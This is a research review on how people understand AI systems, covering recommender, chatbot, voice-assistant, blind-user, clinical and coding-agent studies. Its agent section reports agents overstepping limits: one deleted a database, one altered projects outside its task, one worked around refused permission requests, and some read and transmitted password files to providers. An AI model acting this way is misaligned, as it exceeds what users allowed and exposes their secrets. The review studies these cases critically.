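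Kunkel and colleagues then turned this process into a card sort for 170 people recruited online. Each participant chose one of eight recommender systems they regularly came across and received 35 cards. Sixteen named actions that such systems typically perform, such as "Recording my mouse clicks". Twelve were distractors naming misconceptions or side issues, such as "Employees suggest items for me". Four showed only a question mark, for steps where participants thought something happened but did not know what, and three were blank for participants to fill in. Participants placed as many cards as they liked in up to seven consecutive steps.

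The researchers then calculated how different each pair of participants was:

dissimilarity = 0.7 × *d* + 0.3 × *q*

Here *d* measures how many steps apart the two people placed the cards they both used, and *q* is the difference in how many cards they used. The weights reflect the researchers' view that the order of the cards matters more than the number. The result measures agreement, not accuracy, since two people who both put "Employees suggest items for me" in the first step count as more alike whether or not they are right.

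A clustering program started with every participant as a separate group and kept merging the most similar groups. The researchers settled on three.

| | Concept-based | Procedural | Social-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 79 | 25 |
| Average number of cards used | 8.5 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| How well the card sort expressed their ideas (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.46 | 2.82 |
| How transparent the system seemed (1–5) | 3.76 | 4.09 | 3.88 |
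| Trust in the system (1–7) | 3.85 | 4.04 | 4.20 |

The concept-based group sorted cards by topic, such as the user's profile. The procedural group arranged them roughly in the order recommender systems are thought to work. The third group arranged them in no clear pattern, and its members were more likely to describe the system as humanlike and empathetic.

It is less certain that these groups represent three kinds of mental model. They scored 0.237 for separation on a scale from −1 to 1, so the boundaries are blurred. They also differ sharply in how many cards their members used, which the formula counts directly. Members of the third group placed nearly all 35 cards on average, including the distractors. Kunkel and colleagues took this as a sign of an extensive mental model, but some of these people may just have thought they were supposed to use every card.

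The format probably influenced the results too. Seven numbered steps encourage people to describe a procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that participants had no good way to show feedback loops or parallel actions. Participants hardly ever used the question mark cards, but they were probably unsure of some steps, since they rated their technical knowledge at only 1.87 out of 5 on average.

The study provides less evidence about whether participants' beliefs were accurate. On average, about a quarter of the cards participants placed were distractors, which suggests that misconceptions were common. But the companies do not publish exactly how their systems work, and Kunkel and colleagues say they cannot claim their own sequence of steps as a ground truth. A distractor might be correct for one of the eight services if that service's employees choose some of the items.

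The procedural group rated its systems 0.33 points more transparent than the concept-based group did (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.64). The researchers note that this may reflect only an impression of understanding, since the products explained little and the participants knew little about the technology. The evidence that the social-focused group had higher trust is even weaker, because the researchers did not single out that difference as moderate or large. The study also did not test whether anyone's trust was deserved, so it cannot show which group's trust was best calibrated.

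Because answers differed little between the eight services, Kunkel and colleagues also conclude that people's perceptions of a recommender system depend more on their mental model than on the system. But the study had only 170 participants, an average of about 21 per service, so it could easily have missed real differences.

### What most studies do

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They recorded how each study defined and elicited mental models, and what type of model its method assumed people have.

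Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others examined lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants or chatbots. The two kinds of results are not interchangeable. For example, a programmer may be right that coding agents in general can read any file in a project, but wrong to assume this of an agent with restricted access.

Much of the earlier research tested only whether people knew how a system behaves or how it works inside. The review found that studies of AI also examine two other kinds of belief. In analogical models, users liken the system to something else, as when a student treats a chatbot as a search engine. In anthropomorphic models, they attribute human qualities to it. Either kind can lead a user to expect the wrong thing, but a test with only technical questions would miss both.

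Researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of what mental models are, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on automated vehicles. If car researchers mostly use one method and chatbot researchers another, the differences they find between drivers' and chatbot users' mental models may come partly from the methods. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy end with nine practical guidelines meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make studies easier to compare.

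The results also depend on when researchers ask. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental models people bring to an AI, which come mostly from prior beliefs, from those they develop by using it. Someone who is paid a small amount to use an unfamiliar system for 15 minutes has little time to learn when it makes mistakes and little to lose by misjudging it. Short online experiments can therefore capture people's initial mental models and the beginnings of those they develop through use, but not what a user believes after a year and several updates.

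### Problems with the answers

Asking users about a belief can create it. Norman warned in 1983 that people asked why they did something tend to give a reason even if they had none before. The programmer may never have wondered whether the agent respects .gitignore until a researcher asks, and will then work out an answer on the spot. Teach-back has a similar effect, because explaining something helps people learn it. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies in which people who had to explain a system in detail realised they understood it less well than they had thought. This is useful in training, but it means the researcher has changed the mental model while measuring it. As a precaution, researchers can watch people use the system first, then ask open questions, and mention specific features last.

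People also know things they can't put into words. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, note that people typically form their mental models of technology from experience, and they may never have had to explain what they learned. A regular user may sense that a chatbot's answer is "off" without being able to say why, so an interview would understate what this person knows. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) therefore argues for using records of how people play a game with an AI, as well as what they consciously report. *Intentional or Designed?* measures brain activity, which avoids errors of memory. A brain recording may show that an AI's failure conflicted with what a person expected, but it can't show what the person expected.

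People also state beliefs that they do not act on. The programmer might say in an interview that the agent can read every file, but still start it in a folder full of passwords because moving them is a nuisance. Behaviour alone is no more reliable than an interview, since another programmer might do the same without knowing that the agent can read them. The first programmer needs an easier way to keep passwords out of the agent's reach, while the second needs to learn that the agent has access to them.

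Hoffman and colleagues cite two older studies in which different measures gave conflicting results. In one, people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In the other, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. There is also evidence that different methods can give the same result, but a researcher who uses only one method cannot tell whether others would match it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using several.

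Since this takes time, they suggest eliciting mental models in detail from 10 to 12 representative participants. If those with better models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. With AI, this shortcut can miss false beliefs. The programmer with the false belief about .gitignore will perform well on every project that contains no secrets, so a test made up of such projects would never reveal the problem. Performance can show how good a mental model is only if the test includes cases near the error boundary, where a wrong belief leads to a wrong action.

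### Is "mental model" the right concept?

Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" and with "sensemaking", the process of working out what is going on when something is new or confusing. They leave open whether mental models are distinct from these, and whether designers could learn the same things in another way.

The distinction arguably matters little. A researcher who asks 20 people how chatbots work will get the same transcripts whatever the study calls their beliefs, and the review of 88 studies describes many such beliefs as lay theories. Researchers can also miss each other's results when they use different labels.

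The terms "folk theory", "sensemaking" and "mental model" draw attention to different things. A programmer might read on a forum that coding agents always respect .gitignore, which is a folk theory. When the agent quotes a line from a password file listed there, the programmer tries to work out why, which is sensemaking. Afterwards the programmer expects the agent to read everything and moves the passwords elsewhere, because the mental model has changed. To prevent the error, a company might correct the forum post, make the agent show which files it has opened, or test what its users expect. Researchers who treated all three concepts as the same thing would have trouble saying which of these to try.

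The strongest reason to keep the concept of a mental model is that people use mental models to predict what a system will do, and researchers can check those predictions. Folk theories about a company's motives often produce no predictions to check.

*From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models* argues that research on explainable AI relies almost entirely on what researchers and developers consider a good explanation, and that the concept of a mental model reflects the same bias. It proposes rethinking the concept using "algorithmic imaginaries", a term from media studies for the ways people imagine and experience algorithms.

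This is a fair criticism of studies that treat every departure from the expert's account as an error. An illustrator who worries that an image generator will take away her work may do badly on a quiz about how it was trained, but the quiz does not measure that concern. The criticism is less convincing as an objection to all scoring, because some questions have correct answers that users need to know. For example, a programmer needs to know whether a coding agent sends a password file to an outside company. Experts can supply such answers, but they should not be the only ones to decide which questions to ask.

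## Interview and field studies of particular groups of users

Studies that look closely at how people reason about AI usually have few participants, because interviews take a long time to hold and analyse. They are still good for discovering which beliefs exist. If one user in ten holds a belief, a random sample of 16 has an 81% chance of including at least one person who does (1 − 0.9^16). Measuring how common a belief is requires a survey, because small samples give imprecise estimates and interview researchers often recruit through their own contacts instead of at random. If four people in a random sample of 16 hold a belief, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Interviews are better than surveys for following a person's reasoning from a belief to an action.

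### What changes with use

In *How it works*, Tullio and colleagues (2007) studied for six weeks how eight office workers without technical training used a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. The researchers asked the workers how the system made its predictions and compared their answers with how it actually worked. By the end, the workers had dropped some mistaken beliefs about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models had changed little. They could also describe simple ideas from machine learning in their own words.

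A hypothetical example suggests why details might change more easily than structure. A worker believes that the system listens for voices and applies fixed rules to what it hears. If the system reports that the manager is busy when the office is silent, the worker can tell that it must also use other information. But the worker can still believe in fixed rules, because they can always imagine another rule that explains the report. If this is right, experience mostly corrects beliefs that a single visible event can contradict. The study is small and its system is old, but six weeks of ordinary work tests this much better than a single interview.

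A wrong belief can also last because acting on it works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that some users thought a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation. Others saw it as an extension of the training data or as something that actively processes information, and many admitted they did not understand it. Users with the first belief would start a new chat to "reset" a chatbot that was stuck on a bad instruction. This often helps because a new chat starts with a fresh context, so it seems to confirm the belief. But if the product also stores facts outside the conversation, such as an illness the user mentioned, starting a new chat does not erase them.

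### Searching with a chatbot

The 16 participants in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* knew more about technology than most people. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and all had regularly used chatbots to search for information over the previous year. Participants rated their own technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Of the 14 who gave their details, 13 worked in or studied design or computer science, and all 14 had at least a master's degree.

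In an online session, each participant did four search tasks while thinking aloud, with a 15-minute interview before and after. The tasks were to find a substitute in a recipe, explore an art movement, choose an email service and identify a mushroom. The researchers had built a chatbot on GPT-4 that retrieved web pages and used them to write its answers. Its interface showed more with each task:

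1. only the answer
2. the answer and links to its sources
3. the answer, the links and the search query that the system had written
4. all of these, plus a "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was in the sources.

Nearly all the participants knew that the answers came from a large language model trained on internet data, but 11 were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce a particular response. One had heard that the system calculates the probability of the next word, but then described it as finding resources in a "database" and assembling them. This participant's picture of the system was general enough to fit both accounts.

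The explanation "it predicts a likely answer from internet data" was also too general to explain a single result. One participant noticed that a link supplied with an answer about mushrooms did not mention mushrooms at all. If the system wrote a poor query, the user should reword the question. If the search engine returned a bad page, the user should look for a better one. If the language model wrote the answer from its training instead of the page, the user should distrust the answer. The explanation is equally true in all three cases, so it does not help the user choose. To explain one result, a user has to know about the steps that differ from one answer to the next, such as whether the system searched the web, what query it used and what it took from earlier in the conversation, and few participants knew much about these.

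Most people did not learn about these steps from being shown some of them. Participants liked the links and often opened them, but the links did not make it clear that the system had searched the web. Some had previously used chatbots that made up links. Three participants with richer mental models did make the connection, and the query and links together suggested it to two people. Others used the displayed query to continue the search in an ordinary search engine, which was a sensible way to check an answer and did not require understanding how the chatbot worked.

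Average satisfaction was 5.00 out of 7 with the plainest interface, then 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 with three increasingly transparent ones. Everyone used the interfaces in the same order, so the drop could be due to tiredness or growing impatience rather than transparency. The ratings also varied widely between people, and the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

Participants sometimes trusted the chatbot too much, but they also became suspicious when an answer conflicted with their assumptions, even if the answer was correct and they knew little about the topic. Some were disappointed when the chatbot sent them to an expert instead of answering a risky question. One said the chatbot "did a spectacular job in like not killing me" but had not completed the task.

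### Filling in the middle

For *Alexa, What's Inside of You*, Horstmann and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people at a citizen science workshop to draw how a voice assistant works. Every drawing showed that the user says something, something happens and the assistant responds. Thirteen people showed how the assistant receives speech, for example by recording it. Only six showed how it then processes the information, and five showed how it produces its reply.

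Some people may have forgotten to draw the processing step, but that step matters for privacy because a recording may go to a company's computers at that point. Someone who doesn't know what happens there has little basis for deciding what to say near the device.

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of what people are willing to tell chatbots, found that users had three different accounts of how ChatGPT produces an answer. Four participants had only a vague idea, which the researchers labelled "magic", that a message goes to a language model or database and an answer comes back. Others saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that interprets the question, gathers information and then writes a reply. A third group, all with technical backgrounds, saw it as a "stochastic parrot", a single trained model that generates the whole response.

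Participants also differed about what happened to the text they typed. Some thought the company used it to judge the quality of answers, while others thought it became training data. For someone deciding whether to mention a medical condition, what happens to the text probably matters more than how ChatGPT produces its answers.

### Blind users of generative AI

Blind people often use chatbots through a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud, so they may miss cues that sighted users see. For *How Blind People Use and Understand Generative AI Tools*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind and visually impaired people, 17 of them in the US. All used chatbots and Be My AI, which describes photographs. Participants demonstrated the tools over a video call and then explained how they thought the tools worked. The researchers left out drawing tasks, which would have been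 hard for participants.

One study found seven mental models of text-generating tools, and one person could hold several. Das (2024) rated the accuracy of four of these models in *From Practice to Perception*, a talk about the study.

| Mental model | What participants believed | Das's rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Google search on steroids" | The tool finds its answers on the internet | Somewhat flawed |
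| "King of knowledge" | It searches an enormous database for keywords | Flawed |
| "Word generating machine" | It predicts which words come next | Relatively accurate |
| Stored prompts | It keeps users' conversations and draws on them for later answers | Somewhat flawed |
| "More in-depth AI" | It is like Alexa or an older image-description app, but more thorough and conversational | None |
| Partner, friend or secretary | It is like a person who helps with work and never judges | None |
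| "Still a computer" | It is worse than people at mathematics, subtle reasoning and creative work | None |

Some of these beliefs have become more or less accurate since the interviews took place in early 2024. The first was wrong about ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the internet, but right about Microsoft's Copilot, which could. One participant used both and supposed that they probably worked the same way. Many chatbots can now search, so a user who never revised this belief may be right more often than before. The belief that chatbots are bad at mathematics, by contrast, is now badly out of date for the best models.

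The database model can do more harm. Sara (the participants' names are pseudonyms) said that if ChatGPT did not know something, she would not find it anywhere else. Someone who believes this may give up looking for information that an ordinary search would find. Ethan knew the term "large language model" but thought it meant a huge collection of data that the computer searches. A quiz that tested only whether he recognised the term would not have revealed this error.

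A more accurate model of how the tool works did not guarantee caution either. Adam, who designs accessible products and has programming experience, described chatbots as word-generating machines, yet he thought ChatGPT was right "99.999% of the time" on general points. This is weak evidence because it is one person's casual estimate.

Part of the difference between blind and sighted users comes from the interface. ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting answers had no labels that a screen reader could read, and many participants did not know that the voting buttons existed. When the chatbot said it was sorry that they were blind, some typed a correction, hoping that this would improve later answers. Sighted users in the earlier study of disclosure thought that ChatGPT learned from the voting buttons, which were part of the system image they had but many blind users did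 not. The comparison is suggestive, though the studies took place at different times and used different tasks.

Participants could catch only some of the errors in Be My AI's description of a test photograph. The app described a man with a white cane in his left hand and the lead of a black Rottweiler guide dog in his right. Three participants doubted the breed, and one explained that Rottweilers are not usually guide dogs. Ethan asked the app to prove that this was a guide dog, and it replied that it had assumed so because of the cane. The description also put the cane and the lead in the wrong hands, which participants could not have detected from general knowledge about dogs or canes.

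When participants heard about errors like this, they often blamed the photograph. Sara suspected that the picture had been reversed during the upload. Ethan said of chatbots, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." The input is sometimes at fault, and a better photograph can help. But users who always blame themselves will have trouble learning the error boundary, because they mistake the tool's failures for their own.

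Checking is also harder without sight. Adnin and Das found that whether people checked an answer depended on what they needed it for, the stakes, how easily they could verify it and how believable it seemed. For example, if a wrong description of a photograph would waste 30 minutes and the user thinks there is a 20% chance of an error, checking is worth up to 6 minutes. It is therefore worthwhile for someone who can check in 3 minutes, but not for someone who needs 12 minutes to find a sighted helper. A researcher who only counted how often they checked would wrongly conclude that the second person trusted the tool more, even though both think it equally likely to be wrong.

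Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that AI was starting to replace asking relatives to read a label or describe a scene. This gives users more independence, which Adnin and Das's participants valued highly, but it may also remove the person who would have noticed when the AI misread a label.

A few months later, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind screen reader users in the US for *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025). These participants treated all information as tentative, whether it came from AI or from people, and looked for useful clues in sources they knew to be unreliable. Adnin and Das, by contrast, had found that their participants tended to play down errors. The samples may have differed, or the questions may have brought out different attitudes in similar people, since someone can think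 an app is nearly always right and still treat each description as provisional. Neither study measured how many false descriptions people accepted, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), which asked blind users about getting help with computer problems, found that AI answers often referred to things on the screen that these users could not see, when they needed exact keystrokes or menu paths. An instruction like "Click the blue icon in the corner" may be correct and still leave a blind person stuck halfway through a task. The error boundary therefore depends partly on the user, and a sighted tester could easily misjudge where it lies.

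### Clinicians and patients

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about systems that support medical decisions. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output and fit it into their work, while the experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned by experimenting and largely relied on institutions to establish whether a system deserved trust. They reported little legal or organisational support when a system made a mistake.

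Neither kind of information necessarily covers the error boundary. A doctor may know how to act on a risk score and that the system is 90% accurate overall, but not whether it works for an 85-year-old with two other illnesses. Performance figures for different types of patient would help, as long as they came with advice on what to do when the system is weak. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited to the study took part, so those with the least time for AI, or the least interest in it, may be missing.

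*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark as they tried out a system on invented patient records. The system used questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatments a patient needed, such as one for depression or panic disorder. The psychologists first worked out what the system was doing, then considered the risks, and finally decided when they would rely on it. They accepted it for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, provided there were safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk.

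The psychologists' trust grew when the system showed how uncertain it was and which answers counted for and against its prediction, which resembled their own reasoning. But a wrong prediction can also come with an explanation that sounds clinically sensible, and a study of how trust forms cannot establish whether the psychologists would have noticed the error.

Patients can also set limits without knowing much about AI. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used language models for support. Participants drew on past experience of therapy to decide what a chatbot was good for. They found it effective for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for crises.

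The psychologists and the patients both objected to using AI in more dangerous situations. This is sensible, because errors there do more damage. But the seriousness of a problem does not reliably predict whether the AI will get it wrong. A chatbot could give poor advice about mild anxiety, and a user who watches for errors only in a crisis might not notice.

### Differences and similarities between groups

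Technical expertise is the factor most clearly linked to how people think language models work. In the disclosure study and among blind users, those who thought that a chatbot predicts words had technical backgrounds, except for some blind users whose partners worked in technology. This knowledge can help someone anticipate where a chatbot will make errors. When Adam asked ChatGPT for ten sentences in Maori, two were ungrammatical, and he suggested that the training data contained little Maori. The same reasoning would lead him to expect errors in other languages with little text online. But his very high estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy, and the confusion among the well-educated search users, suggest that technical knowledge is not enough.

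A person's role affects which parts of a system they care about, even within one field. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, a review of research on mental health care, reports that counsellors and psychotherapists were curious and optimistic about AI as an addition to therapy, but worried about privacy, bias and the loss of human connection. Mental health nurses were more concerned about whether AI could understand human experience. These attitudes are not necessarily beliefs about how a system works, but they suggest that a single explanation for all clinicians would leave out what some of them want to know.

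What people can access also affects which risks they notice. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) compared sighted and blind people's views of AI-generated media. Blind participants often saw such content as a net benefit because they had long relied on AI to describe images. They also played down certain risks. Warnings that treat all AI-generated content as suspect may therefore be less persuasive to people who depend on it every day.

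There is less evidence on culture. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information describes a study of blind users in which one participant found that an AI tool failed to recognise groceries less common in the United States. This shows that the same product can be less reliable for some cultural groups, but not that the groups think about it differently. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people from several cultures the same questions about the same system. Danish psychologists and American screen reader users differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of culture.

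There is also little evidence about age differences. Most of the search users who gave their details were between 25 and 34, and only three of Adnin and Das's participants are known to have been 55 or older. *Alexa, I Do Not Want to Be Patronized* (2023) focused on older adults, but it examined their attitudes to voice assistants, which do not show whether they understood the devices correctly. Children may differ again, and findings about adults cannot replace interviews with children.

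Some blind users, technically experienced search users and participants in the disclosure study believed that the system looks up its answers in a database or on the internet. Some of the voice-assistant drawings also included database requests. These studies used different methods and systems, so the belief is unlikely to be limited to one sample, but the studies cannot show how many people hold it.

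People in several groups also compared AI to a person, but this did not lead them all to trust it. One search user thought of chatbots as entry-level assistants and therefore checked everything they produced. Adam treated his chatbot as a partner whose quirks he had learned. The kind of person someone compares an AI to may matter more for trust than whether they make the comparison at all.

Both the search users and the blind users sometimes checked an answer by asking the chatbot whether it was sure, repeating the question or trying another chatbot. This can reveal an error that varies from one attempt to the next, but not one that the tool makes every time. Be My AI consistently put the cane and the dog's lead in the wrong hands, so asking it again would have made the mistake look more credible.

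## Studies of people who delegate work to AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent acts by itself, so a user's false belief about the agent can do damage before the user sees any output, as happened when a coding agent deleted a database. People who delegate work to an agent need to know which files and accounts it can read, which it can change, what it keeps between sessions, when it will stop to ask, and which of its actions are irreversible.

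All of this is functional knowledge, which users can have without understanding how a language model works. But the answers depend on the product, its settings and the computer it runs on. If an agent can edit only files with a saved history, the user can often undo its mistakes quickly, but the same agent with access to an email account can send a message that nobody can recall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, but users still have to recognise those actions.

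### How a password file reaches the provider

A programmer who believes that .gitignore hides a file from a coding agent is generalising from what it does in Git. Programmers often keep passwords in a file named .env inside the project folder and list it in .gitignore so that Git, the version-control software, leaves it out of the copies of the code they share. But that instruction applies only to Git, and the file is still on the disk, where the agent can open it.

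Suppose the programmer asks the agent to fix a login error. The agent searches the project and opens .env to see which database the program uses, which adds the password in that file to its context. The language model usually runs on the provider's computers, so the agent sends the context there with its next request. Infisical, which sells password management software, describes the same path. No attack is involved, and the agent may well fix the error, so the programmer has no reason to suspect a problem. The harm depends on how long the provider keeps requests and who can read them.

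Kevin Roleke placed realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded every message that two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, sent to their providers. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, both agents sent at least one secret from every project on every run. An agent given that prompt is likely to open configuration files, so the leak rate in ordinary work may be lower.

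Something close to the programmer's belief is true of some products. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a file named .agentsignore, which uses the same syntax as .gitignore and stops Docker's agent from reading or changing the files it lists. Someone who learned on that product could easily keep the belief when using one where it is false.

Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* warns that ignore files control only what an agent reads directly. If the agent runs a program that prints its password in an error message, the password enters the agent's context even though the agent never opened the file that stores it.

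*Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes a stricter arrangement in which a password manager prompts the user for approval whenever a program tries to read the .env file. The programmer approves the request if the application needs the file to run and refuses if the agent is only scanning the folder. But the agent may launch the application itself, and the programmer admits that it would then be easy to approve the wrong request, so permission requests protect people only if they can tell which program is requesting access and why.

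### What practitioners understand and permit

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. The survey respondents were more confident, with 73.0% reporting full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none, while 1.7% were unsure.

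Yet 62.6% of the respondents also doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to do. At least 41 of the 115 must therefore have reported both full understanding and doubt. A person can report both because the interviewees mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and lists of commands, but were less sure how an agent decided what to do, when it would ask permission and what happened to their data. To find out what an agent had done, 73.9% of respondents reviewed its changes by hand, 67.0% read its logs or reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. These checks happen after the agent has acted, so they can catch a bad edit but can't stop a password from leaving the computer.

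When a request appears, practitioners rely on rules of thumb.

| Response | Type of request or situation | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Isolated or controlled environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| | Trusted tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards against risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
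| | Request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

These rules work well against damage, since reading a file can't break a program the way deleting one can, but they protect secrets badly because an agent can leak what it reads. At least 64 of the 107 respondents both favoured read-only requests and said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Those answers are consistent if the agent names the sensitive file and asks before reading it. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the agent asked before running commands or modifying files, and does not list reading. A user who would have refused may never get the chance, and only 26.2% of respondents said they watched which files an agent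 read.

Respondents also varied in how closely they read requests. Some said they read them carefully (47.7%), some skimmed them (33.6%) and some approved them by default (20.6%). Most were more careful when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (76.6%) or was unexpected (63.6%). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. When asked separately about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention, far more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully, so these self-reports depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

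### Supervising the work afterwards

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents would interrupt or redirect a running agent, 52.3% checked the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance, 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Respondents could choose several answers. 70.1% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% stepped back once an agent had proved reliable. Deadlines can also reduce checking, as with one interviewee who had three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything."

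Two interviewees had problems that reading the requests more closely might not have prevented. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task did not call for. The other refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the user could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Saying "no" to a request to read a password file might mean only "don't open that file" or also "don't try anything that needs the password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean.

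The participants were volunteers who described their own habits, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. No one checked the answers of the 73.0% who reported full understanding against what their agents did.

### What users want to know

Brachman and colleagues tested a different kind of agent, a chatbot that searched for information, with 24 employees of a large international technology company. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of their study, 17 participants described the chatbot in terms of search and only nine mentioned concepts such as language models. Many judged an answer by simple features such as length instead of the credibility of its sources, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers.

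They wanted to know how the chatbot found its sources and decided which mattered most. Sixteen wanted more detail about its logic, but only 11 of them opened the details available. Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap among practitioners, of whom 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done and 42.1% sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read. These findings are not necessarily inconsistent, because a record is useful after something goes wrong even if nobody reads it on an ordinary day. But offering more detail will not correct users' mental models if they don't open it.

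### Briefing an agent and briefing a colleague

Instructions are also evidence of what people believe, because people tend to include what they think the reader will otherwise get wrong. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI to choose a project that would take months and describe it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied between participants. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human.

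The briefs for people gave a goal and left the method open, while the briefs for AI prescribed the outputs, often listed the sources to use, and set points at which the AI had to stop and report. Participants expected the AI to follow instructions literally and to "steamroll right ahead" when it should have asked a question. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

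Participants also wrote longer briefs because they thought of human attention as scarce and the AI's as nearly unlimited. They gave the AI material they would have been embarrassed to send a colleague. A long brief may therefore show low confidence in the AI's judgement, high confidence in how much it can read, or both.

Nobody gave the briefs to an AI, so the study cannot show whether it needed such close direction. Participants imagined models from the generation of Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which newer models have long since surpassed. If later models infer intentions better, people who still direct them this closely may be following an outdated mental model, although an unnecessary instruction usually does little harm.

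Users do write such instructions in real projects. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of standing rules that engineers at a global technology company had written for a coding agent. Besides setting coding standards, the engineers told the agent to keep to the task, ask when unsure, and present a plan for approval before carrying it out. The rule about keeping to the task would address the case of the agent that changed projects it had not been asked to change. The files show what the engineers wanted, but not whether they expected the agent to obey.

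### What users expect an agent to remember

Users disagree about whether AI systems remember too little or too much. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* who thought memory ended with the conversation would not expect an agent to bring up last month's work. Petridis and colleagues' participants, however, hoped for an AI that would do so, building up its understanding of a project over months and making unexpected connections instead of needing the background again each time. Some of the rules Dong and colleagues found likewise told the agent to record its mistakes and learn from them.

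An agent can keep information in more places than a chatbot user might expect, and Lin's distinction between weights, context and external stores helps to tell them apart. Suppose a programmer tells an agent on Monday not to touch the billing folder. If the instruction exists only in the context, it will be gone when the programmer starts a new session on Tuesday. If the agent writes it into the project's rules file, it will still apply on Tuesday, and it may also apply to a colleague who shares the project without knowing about the instruction. The programmer needs to know which of these happened, but can't tell if the agent replies "Understood" in both cases.

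Permissions can also outlast the action they were granted for. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot let users approve an action either once or for a session or longer. Someone who picks the longer option to get rid of a prompt and later forgets having done so will wrongly expect the agent to ask again.

### What usage logs show

Companies that run agents can observe far more people. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

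Anthropic's explanation is that users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and fits the 69.2% of practitioners who said they interrupt or redirect agents. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and those who disliked the product may have left before their 750th session. The interruption rate also does not measure how many dangerous actions users catch, because they interrupt for various reasons. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

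Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about five per instruction from a novice. Experts here are people who know the subject of the task, such as an accountant who can say which rules a script must enforce. Novices' sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Knowing the subject seems to help people delegate more and still get what they want, though an AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts.

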